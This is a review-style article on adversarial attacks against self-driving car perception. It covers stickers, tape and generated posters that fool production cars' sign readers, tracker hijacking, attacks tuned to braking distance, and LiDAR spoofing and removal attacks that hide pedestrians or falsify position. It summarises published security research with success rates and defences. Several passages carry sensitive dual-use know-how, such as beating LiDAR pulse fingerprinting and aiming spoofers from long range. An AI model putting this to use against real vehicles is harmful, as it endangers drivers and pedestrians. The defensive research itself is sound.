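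The low speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so a camera at 20 frames per second gives it roughly 450 chances to recognise the sign. At 35 mph, it gets about 64. A hiding attack may therefore work better at normal road speed, unless motion blur spoils the pattern.

The researchers put up the signs temporarily in a place where no map would have shown them, so map data can't explain why the attacks failed. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers about their results. But the cars are anonymous, so owners can't tell whether theirs is the vulnerable model, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same car after a software update.

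Wang and colleagues also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high. They count every car sold by five brands, although they tested only four, and they assume that one model represents everything its manufacturer sells.

The biggest limitation is that each pattern was built on a public model and tested without being adapted to the car. An attacker who rents a car of the same make and model as the intended victim's can test many patterns and keep the ones that work, so 6.67% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve.

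### Attackers with a car to practise on

Researchers had shown the value of practice several years earlier, with one or two cars at a time. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks that a Chinese security team developed on a Tesla Model S. The team had hacked into the car's computer, so it could feed images directly to the neural networks and read their outputs. The team still couldn't compute gradients, because Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit form and compiled some layers as private code. Training a surrogate was also too slow, because each test image took at least a second.

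Instead, the team used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a set of random noise patterns, here 50, and scores each one on the target. It then moves each pattern partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best pattern in the group, and repeats. The team tried it on the automatic wipers, which Tesla controls with a network that detects water in images from a windshield camera. Barely visible changes to an image file raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, well above the threshold of about 0.25 for starting the wipers.

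This pixel-space attack didn't carry over directly to the physical world, because the team couldn't alter every pixel the camera recorded. So the team put a screen in front of the car and adjusted the picture based on how the car reacted. Fine black and white speckles had little effect, perhaps because the camera couldn't resolve them. A blotchy computer-generated texture, similar to the surface of water or stone, started the wipers. Tesla replied that a television directly in front of the windshield is "not a real-world situation that drivers would face."

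The team also made the car miss a lane line, but only with patches so conspicuous that they would probably alert the driver, and it concluded that lane recognition was quite robust. It was easier to make the car detect a false lane. Three small stickers on the road at an intersection made the car, in its automatic steering mode, detect a lane that led towards oncoming traffic. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla said that a driver can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. The report doesn't give the number of trials. These attacks also don't test transfer, because the team developed them on the car itself.

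Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, did rely on transfer, but they screened their signs first. They worked for Harman, which has a business unit for car security. They trained two classifiers on German speed limit signs and used a version of EOT to make signs that would pass for a different limit. They favoured changes in shades of grey to make the pattern look like wear or sun damage.

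They expected fewer than 5% of these signs to fool a real car, and the car's sign reader worked only while the car was moving, which made testing slow. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photos through a third classifier with a different design. They kept about 100 candidates that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. Then they chose some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

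On a test track in the Negev desert, Morgulis and colleagues drove a car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. This rate covers only signs that had passed the screening, so it isn't comparable to the 6.67% in the rooftop test. The two groups also defined success differently, because Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the car displayed nothing, which was the result Wang and colleagues wanted. Morgulis and colleagues did count it as a success when an altered sign made the reader freeze for about a minute, although they couldn't explain the freeze.

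Their screening method doesn't require any access to the target, so an attacker can discard most of the weak candidates at home and try only the most promising ones on the road.

### A strip of tape

The best-known demonstration came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers designed stickers that fooled their own classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Four stickers on a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85. As the researchers removed the stickers one at a time, the camera kept misreading the sign. Eventually they needed only a strip of black tape about two inches long that extended the middle bar of the 3. When they used a cruise-control feature that takes its speed from the sign reader, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before it reached 85.

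The four stickers are evidence of model transfer. The tape is weaker evidence, because a longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8, and someone could think of that without a surrogate model. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) reports an even simpler trick, in which a plain red film with no calculated pattern hid a stop sign when placed over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. Such cases show that a production camera can be fragile, but not that attacks carry over from public models.

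Mobileye made a similar point about the tape, saying that the change could fool human drivers too, according to Beene's (2020) Bloomberg report, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. The company added that it had designed the system to assist a driver, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. The comparison with human drivers is reasonable for a quick glance at a sign, but it doesn't explain why the camera did worse than McAfee's own classifier, which the researchers could confuse only with several stickers in particular places.

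McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither company had announced plans to fix the older system, but Mobileye said newer versions dealt with it. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign. As in the rooftop test, a result for one car was a poor guide to another, even when both had the same supplier.

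### Posters that cars read as signs

A test from November 2025 had far more success on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an appearing attack called DiffSign. DiffSign starts with a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, and adjusts the picture so that YOLO v5 detects a particular traffic sign in it. It also uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, to remove giveaways such as the word "STOP".

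The result is a 60 cm by 60 cm poster that looks like a logo or street art. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The researchers then drove two cars from unnamed leading brands past the posters ten times in each set-up. Some posters stood in front of the car and others to the side. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning when there was no such sign.

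This attack may have done so much better than those on the rooftop for two reasons. First, an appearing attack needs to fool the car only once during an approach, after which the car keeps the false sign in memory. Second, DiffSign's pictures may contain shapes and colours that many networks associate with a sign, whereas older attacks depend on fine patterns that suit a single network. In a simulation, Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with the appearing version of SIB. SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built on, but less than 7% of the time on six of the seven others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight.

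They made this comparison on research detectors, not on the two cars, so it doesn't settle which reason matters more. Driving the cars past an ordinary poster with similar shapes and colours would also help show how much the calculated pattern adds. Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that an attack built on a public model can work reliably on more than one production car.

### High transfer between research models

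Recent papers continue to report high transfer without testing a car. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) presents AdvAD, which builds a single printed patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. It keeps adjusting how much each one counts so that the patch doesn't exploit the quirks of just one. The idea is that a weakness shared by two networks is more likely to exist in a third.

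Zhu and colleagues tested the patch on three detectors, but they had used two of them to build it. Only SSD, another public detector, was new to the attack. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision (mAP) was 56.89 with a plain grey patch and 32.08 with the AdvAD patch. An older patch built on YOLOv5 alone had lowered it to 37.47, so the new method lowered the score by about five more points. When they included SSD among the detectors used to build the patch, the score fell as low as 21.00, so the attack still works much better when the target is known.

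The patch does transfer, but the evidence comes from one unfamiliar research model. The physical tests add little because Zhu and colleagues give no numbers for them. They printed the patches, photographed them indoors and outdoors, and describe the success rates as high, but show only example pictures.

Automotive Testing Technology International reports that AdvWT, a method that imitates natural damage to a sign, was compared with other attacks across eight recognition networks and two sets of traffic signs. AdvWT had the highest average transfer in most pairings of models. This tests transfer better than trying a single unfamiliar detector, but FTE failed on all four rooftop cars, so such scores may not predict results on production vehicles.

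## When does a misread sign make a car do the wrong thing?

A self-driving car acts on a series of camera frames rather than a single one. In the usual design, a detector looks for objects in each frame, and a tracker links the detections from successive frames into a record of each object's position and motion. A planner uses these records to decide what the car should do, such as stop at a line, and a controller turns the plan into braking, acceleration and steering. An altered sign changes the car's behaviour only if the detector's mistake gets through all these stages.

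### What a tracker does with a missed frame

Detectors also make mistakes on ordinary roads, so engineers design trackers to ignore brief ones. To filter out false alarms, a typical tracker starts a record only after the detector finds an object in H consecutive frames. To cover short gaps in detection, it deletes the record only after the object goes undetected for R consecutive frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

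Once the tracker has a record of a stop sign, the attacker has to suppress every detection for two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. A single correct detection restarts the count. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate of more than 98% per frame to erase an object, which no published attack had achieved. Even at 98%, the chance of fooling all 60 frames in a given two-second period is only about 30% (0.98⁶⁰) if the frames are independent, and at 90% it is about 0.2%.

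The rule for starting a record helps the attacker, though. If the attack works from the moment the sign comes into view, the detector may never find the sign in six consecutive frames, in which case the tracker never starts a record.

Jia and colleagues also found a way to exploit the tracker by putting a patch on another vehicle. For a few frames, the patch makes the detector miss that vehicle and report one of similar size slightly to the side. The tracker treats this as the same vehicle moving sideways and updates the vehicle's recorded speed and direction. After the detector recovers, the false record can last for up to R frames, while the real vehicle has to be detected H times before the tracker creates a new record for it. For example, a parked car could seem to pull out in front of the self-driving car and cause an emergency stop.

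In 20 clips of real driving, this attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. Jia and colleagues edited the recorded frames, so the test doesn't show that a printed patch could place the false box accurately enough on a road. Still, a low success rate per frame can be enough for an attacker who knows how the tracker works.

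### Published attacks in a simulated car

The UC Irvine group behind the rooftop tests had earlier studied what happens after a detector misses a stop sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested RP2, SIB and FTE, three published hiding attacks that the group later tried on production cars. In this study, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

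The researchers took the detection rates from real footage. They printed full-size signs, put them by a road, and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 metres, where a car's camera would lose sight of the sign. They divided this distance into nine bands and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames for each rate. Then, in a driving simulator, they used the sign's simulated position to drop detections at random, matching the detection rate measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo, and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

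The most effective attack, RP2 against YOLO v2, made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. But none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the 71.2% is an average over all nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine bands, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The result also covers only cases where the car handled clean signs well. Wang and colleagues' later results for a redesigned attack leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, because they include only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

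SIB against YOLO v3 is a better example, since this detector found the clean sign in every frame between 15 and 20 metres. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres, which matches the figure in the paper. The detector therefore has to find the sign before the car gets that close. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

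The car covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 11 frames in that time. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of them is 0.096¹¹, or about one in 160 billion.

Real frames aren't independent. At this speed, the car moves only 45 centimetres between frames, so the sign has almost the same size, angle and lighting in each one. Whatever made the detector fail in one frame, such as a reflection, will probably still be there in the next. If all 11 frames succeeded or failed together, the chance of missing the sign in every frame would be 9.6%. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent frames. The simulation can't narrow it down because it drops detections at random, which makes the frames independent.

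A car that first detects the sign this late needs H detections in a row to start a record of it, whereas one correct reading is enough to keep an existing record. If the frames are independent and H is 6, the chance of six detections in a row somewhere in those 11 frames is 81%. If H is 4, the setting in Baidu Apollo, the chance of four in a row is 98%.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

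Wang and colleagues then asked why the attacks had failed, and found that their designers had paid too little attention to how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers who used expectation over transformation gave all the sign sizes in their range equal weight. A car doesn't see them equally often. The width s of a sign in the picture is

s = L · f / D

where L is the sign's real width, D is its distance and f is the camera's focal length. The picture of the sign grows slowly when it is far away and quickly when it is near. At a steady speed, the number of frames the camera takes at each size is proportional to 1/s², so it takes four times as many around a width of 30 pixels as around 60.

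The new method, SysAdv, instead sampled sizes in these proportions and ignored distances that couldn't affect the outcome. Once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, it can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, so the pattern doesn't need to work there. The new range ran from the braking distance to the greatest distance at which the detector could find a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Stop signs run, published attack | Stop signs run, redesigned attack |
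|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for realistic sizes alone and 28 for the narrower range alone. The detectors' average miss rates rose much less. For FTE against YOLO v5, the average miss rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph went from none to all ten runs. Violations therefore depend more on where the misses occur than on the average miss rate.

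Higher speeds helped the attacker because the car needed more distance to brake. At 35 mph, the car had to detect the sign from at least 20 metres away, and the redesigned FTE pattern hid it from YOLO v5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car could stop from a little over 10 metres, and the pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so the car always stopped. The 10% in the table came from a version that Wang and colleagues had smoothed to work better at close range.

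The published attacks could also cause violations. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test at 35 mph with other tracker settings and with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which by the formula above lengthens the braking distance from 20 metres to 36. The original attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with Baidu Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, it caused none. A car that brakes hard when it notices a sign late is therefore safer from this attack than one that always brakes gently.

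The result doesn't extend to pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesign raised this to 82%. Some of these collisions may be due to weak detectors, since the comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. Wang and colleagues inserted the shirt patterns into recorded video instead of filming printed ones.

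All of these figures come from simulated driving in which the attacker had full access to the detector. They are good evidence that the first experiment's zero was due partly to the attacks' design. It is unknown whether the redesigned attack would work on a production car, and the rooftop tests used only the older versions.

### Signs that stay in memory

The cars on the rooftop could remember a sign they had seen, a defence that the simulation lacked. To test how long this memory lasted, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the spot where the sign had been.

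Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there, in all three repetitions at every setting. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot, and Car 2's stop-sign symbol disappeared only after the car had passed. Car 1 no longer showed the sign after even the shortest wait. The longest wait tested was sixty seconds, so the other cars' memory may last longer. A tracker normally keeps an undetected object for at most about three seconds, but Cars 2, 3 and 4 appear to use spatial memorization, which means they store the sign's position and clear it only when they get there.

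It affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Divide the approach into detection windows, each just long enough for the car to recognise a sign and store it. If the car stores the real sign in any window, a hiding attack fails. An appearing attack succeeds if the car stores the false sign in any window. With m independent windows and a success rate of f₁, f₂ and so on in each, the chances of overall success are:

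- Hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose there are ten windows. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each window succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so it is almost twice as likely to work despite being much weaker in any one window. Ten windows would be realistic for a car at 30 mph that can detect a sign from 30 metres away and takes 0.22 seconds to store it.

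Wang and colleagues built the same reasoning into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They set the number of windows to d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the detector can find the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time needed to store the sign. They then measured how well each attack worked at different distances when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

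| Hiding attack | Success averaged over distances | Success with spatial memorization (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB did best because its success rate did not fall very low at any distance. Its lowest rate was 56.6%, between 5 and 10 metres, while FTE's fell to 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres.

The metrics also reversed the ranking of SIB's two versions. Judged by single frames, its hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack. With spatial memorization, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. When the attacker didn't know the target model, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. A defence can defeat a hiding attack by working in a single window, but it has to work in every window to stop a false sign.

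These percentages depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car experiment showed only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. Over a distance of 30 metres, those ranges give between about 2 and 54 windows.

The formulas also treat the windows as independent. The all-or-nothing results on the rooftop suggest that they aren't, since each pass gave the car many chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues took this consistency as evidence that a few more attempts would probably not have changed the results. If an attack tends to succeed or fail in all windows together, the formula's figure is too low for hiding and too high for appearing. If the windows were perfectly linked, the figures in the example above would return to 90% for hiding and 10%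 for appearing.

SysHA is also stricter than the stop-sign simulation in that it counts the hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any distance, even at 5 metres, which is too late to stop a car going 30 mph. RP2 did worst between 5 and 15 metres, which is within that car's braking distance. Late detection matters less for a speed limit sign, because the new limit applies only from the sign onward.

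An attack that makes a car mistake one sign for another is harder to assess, because its effect depends on how the car stores its readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work when the sign is far away. If each new reading replaces the last, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question to later research.

Simulated driving tests support the view that false signs can be more effective than hidden ones, but only with some attack methods. Ma and colleagues, whose posters fooled two production cars, also tested their appearing attack in a simulator with a complete driving system. The car stopped for their false stop sign in every trial but never for false signs made with earlier methods. An appearing attack can therefore fail even though it needs only one window.

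### Other conditions for a dangerous mistake

Even if the planner receives the wrong information, the result depends on the road, the traffic and the car's other data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph tracing the error from the sensor to its physical effect and listed the conditions for each step.

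In Zhang and colleagues' graph, a misread sign leads to a broken traffic rule only if the car has no map data that contradicts the reading and the error matters in that situation. A car with a stop sign on its map can stop even if its camera misses the sign. A car following another may stop anyway because the one in front does, and at an empty junction, running the sign breaks a rule but hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues therefore class misread signs as indirect errors, which lead to braking or a collision only in carefully chosen scenes. They contrast these with a false obstacle straight ahead, which forces a stop almost anywhere. They also note that researchers have mostly tested stop signs and rarely examined the effects of misreading other types.

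The error also usually has to last for many frames, and it has to be close enough to the car to require an immediate response. Zhang and colleagues treat an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as unlikely to produce a continuous error on its own. This cut-off is rough, and even 90% can be far too low, as the earlier calculation with a 60-frame tracker shows. But Zhang and colleagues also recognise that tracking can make an intermittent error continuous, as it does when an attacker hijacks a vehicle's record.

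Software details can also determine whether an attack works. Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict the movement of an object that is going too slowly. An earlier attack relied on the system predicting that a parked car would move, which Apollo wouldn't do. Researchers who build their own pipeline from a detector, a tracker and a predictor can easily miss such safeguards and overestimate how well an attack works.

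The graphs are expert judgements and contain no measured probabilities. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers reviewed graphs of papers they knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how they represented uncertainty. The graphs are more useful for finding a missing condition than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

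For some functions in production cars, few of these conditions apply. In McAfee's tape test, for example, only the driver could keep the misread sign from changing the car's speed.

### Small vehicles with nothing between camera and steering

Recent tests on real hardware show what happens when a car acts on each frame directly. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, published in March, used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their measurements on the second. A network looked at the road and chose a point to steer towards, and a simple controller turned the wheels accordingly. The vehicle had no tracker, map or second type of sensor. (Large networks that handle the whole task of driving are a separate case.)

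Each attack had ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. The figures below are the average change in the steering value, on the vehicle's own scale, and the change in processing time per frame.

| Condition | Steering deviation | Change in processing time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 | +23.8% |
| Many small steps (PGD) | 0.419 | +3,360% |
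| Random noise added to the picture | 0.196 | +8.4% |
| False lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 | −6.5% |

All four attacks changed the steering by at least ten times the normal variation, so errors in the picture do affect the steering when no later stage filters them out. But the first three were pixel-space attacks, in which software altered each picture after the camera had taken it. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's computer. An attacker with that much access could also change the steering command directly, which they also tested.

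The pixel changes were large. Going by the paper's settings, the fast method shifted each colour value by about 57 on a 0-to-255 scale, more than the deliberately generous limit of 51 in the Illinois stop-sign tests. The small-step method started from random noise of up to the same strength, and its ten calculated steps together could shift each value by only a tenth as much. Much of its effect on the steering may therefore have come from the noise. The enormous slowdown occurred because the vehicle's own processor had to compute the attack during the drive, which wouldn't happen with a printed sign.

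The projected lane lines are the most relevant result for an outside attacker, since they required no access to the software. They diverted the steering about as much as the fast pixel-space attack did. But the false markings looked ordinary, so the network was responding to lines visible on the road. The vehicles moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second, and Nguyen and colleagues measured steering values without recording how often a vehicle left its lane or hit something.

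## How hard is it to falsify what a LiDAR, a radar or a camera chip measures?

A sticker changes the scene in front of a camera, but other attacks interfere with the measurement itself. A false echo makes a LiDAR register a point in empty air, and a flickering laser leaves stripes in a photograph. These attacks test Morris's claim that a car's visual data are "less easily manipulated" than an image file.

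Some specialists agree with him about LiDAR. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, write that LiDAR point clouds are less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images, but that such attacks are possible and growing more sophisticated. An attacker can adjust the regular grid of numbers in an image file, whereas a point cloud is sparse and irregular, and an outsider can move one of its points only by changing when light reaches the sensor.

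### Distance as a delay

A LiDAR calculates the distance d from the speed of light c and the delay t between a laser pulse and its echo:

d = c × t / 2

We divide by two because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each extra nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. To move a point by 10 metres, an attacker has to shift its echo by 2 × 10 / 300,000,000 seconds, or about 67 nanoseconds.

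Making a LiDAR record an object farther away than the attacker's device is simple in principle, because the device can receive a pulse and send it back late. Faking an object closer to the car than the device is much harder. If the device is 50 metres away, the pulse takes 167 nanoseconds to reach it, and an immediate reply arrives back after 333, which the LiDAR records as 50 metres. An echo from 40 metres would arrive after 267 nanoseconds, so to imitate one the device has to fire 67 nanoseconds before the LiDAR's pulse reaches it. The attacker therefore has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and in which direction.

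### From ten false points to six thousand

Researchers first made a LiDAR report false objects in 2015 by relaying its own pulses back to it from a metre away. In 2017, another group synchronised a laser with the LiDAR's firing pattern and could then place false points closer to the LiDAR than the spoofing device was, but only ten of them.

In 2019, the Adv-LiDAR attack applied the method of image attacks to LiDAR. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), its designers found that the machine-learning detector made spoofing difficult. They therefore used their knowledge of the detector to calculate which arrangement of about 60 false points would register as an obstacle, and reported a success rate of 75%. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the result as a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu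 Apollo. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues spoofed 200 stable points without needing to know the detector's internals.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) set out to test two weaknesses in this line of research. Since 2017, researchers had relied on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. From 2019 on, those who added false objects also assumed that an attacker could arrange the false points in any shape, which nobody had clearly demonstrated. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16's scan, in the shape of a car, a person and written text.

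With that many points, the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the neural network, because a detector that reports a car when the data contain the outline of a car is working correctly. Training it on adversarial examples, which partly protects an image classifier, would not help much.

### What newer LiDARs prevent

Sato and colleagues then tested nine LiDAR models, and the VLP-16 was the only one into which they could inject a chosen shape. Many newer models have one or both of two features that manufacturers added so that LiDARs on neighbouring cars would not disturb each other:

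- Timing randomization varies the moment at which each pulse leaves the sensor. If that moment shifts unpredictably by up to a microsecond, the false points scatter over 150 metres.
- Pulse fingerprinting appears to work by sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap between them. The sensor accepts an echo only if its gap matches.

Both features make it harder to add an object. Removing one is easier because the attacker doesn't need to put the false points anywhere in particular. Sato and colleagues describe an attack called high-frequency removal, in which the spoofer fires so rapidly that a false pulse arrives during almost every measurement. Random points replace the real ones, and the objects in that part of the scan disappear. The attacker doesn't need to know the LiDAR's firing pattern or anything about the detector, and timing randomization offers no protection. The attack removed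 more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

Fingerprinting resisted this attack well at first. A false pair of pulses passes the check only if its gap matches, which happened about 2% of the time in the original attack. Firing faster improves the odds, but it overheats the laser, which weakens its pulses until the LiDAR registers the real echoes instead. The same research groups later avoided the overheating by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so that the laser could cool in between. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted Hesai sensors, this adaptive attack removed 96% to 100% of the points in a 20-degree sector.

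A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match but would require more pulses. The manufacturer would then have to either increase the laser power, which may harm people's eyes, or divide the same power among more pulses, which would shorten the range.

### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Until 2025, no one had spoofed a LiDAR from more than 15 metres away, or one moving towards the attacker at more than 5 km/h. That year, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues raised these figures to 110 metres and 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres, and an ordinary camera can't pick out the LiDAR. The researchers located it with an infrared camera, which shows the LiDAR's own laser as a bright spot.

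The researchers put the spoofer and a pedestrian ten metres apart beside the lane of a private test road. A human driver passed them four times at each of six speeds, and the researchers ran object detectors on the recorded scans. The Livox Horizon randomizes its timing. The Hesai AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, so it faced the adaptive attack. The table gives the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the 60 km/h runs.

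| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon result is strong because, from 10 to 40 metres, the detector never missed the pedestrian without the attack and missed nearly every time with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking, so its last chance to react is when the pedestrian is 20 to 30 metres away. It covers those ten metres in 0.6 seconds, during which a typical LiDAR completes 6 to 12 scans. If the scans are independent, an attack that works on 96% of them has a 61% to 78% chance of hiding the pedestrian in all of them. A tracker that ignores isolated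 detections would raise the chance that the pedestrian stays hidden.

The success rates make the AT128 result look stronger than it is. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack had its clearest effect beyond 50 metres, where it made the detector miss a pedestrian it otherwise always found. It therefore took away the car's early warning, but the car may still have had time to brake.

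Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, with an older Velodyne VLP-32c as its LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. Its software grouped nearby points into objects with a fixed rule rather than a neural network, so neither result depends on a flaw in machine learning.

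The researchers kept speeds low for safety and because of the limits of the test site. Nobody has demonstrated the full attack, from laser to collision, at road speed. The platform also does not represent a commercial robotaxi well, since a robotaxi's operator may have added its own defences. The researchers told several companies that use LiDAR about the attack before publishing it.

Adding false objects remains difficult on the road, even with an old sensor. At 60 km/h, the team injected an average of 1,016 points into the VLP-32c's scan when the false wall was 20 to 30 metres away, but only 410 when it was within 10 metres and 248 at 50 to 60 metres. The wall never spanned more than about 10 degrees, though at 25 metres that is about 4.5 metres across, enough to block a lane. Zhang and colleagues list the small number of points and the narrow angle among the main limits of spoofing, and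 consider false objects closer than 5 metres especially hard to create. They suggest that a false vehicle further away could have the same effect as a close one if it seemed to be moving into the car's path.

### Noticing the attack

A removal attack fills part of the scan with noise, so it should be easy to notice. Sato and colleagues propose that a car check for such random patterns and slow down when it finds one. This would prevent some collisions, but it would also let an attacker severely slow traffic.

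Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still ranks high-frequency removal among the most effective attacks. The paper argues that once the LiDAR has reduced its signals to points, almost nothing is left to reconstruct the scene from, so a defence has to start from the full light signal that the sensor receives. In *From Lab to Road*, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) also used the raw signal, in their case to detect spoofing. Most commercial LiDARs don't make that signal available to the car's software, so the sensor's manufacturer would probably have to provide this kind of defence.

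### Giving a car the wrong position

Self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, a program shifts and rotates the latest scan until it best fits a stored map or the previous scan. The shift shows how far the car has moved.

Some LiDAR points matter more than others for locating the car. In a tunnel, the side walls fix the car's distance from each side but reveal little about how far along the tunnel it is. A few pillars or signs may supply nearly all of that information. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose where to attack. For each scan along a route, it calculates the direction in which the scan constrains the car's position least, then identifies the points that contribute most to fixing the position in that direction. If these points are close together, a single spoofer, which can affect a sector of about 80 degrees, could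 overwrite most of them.

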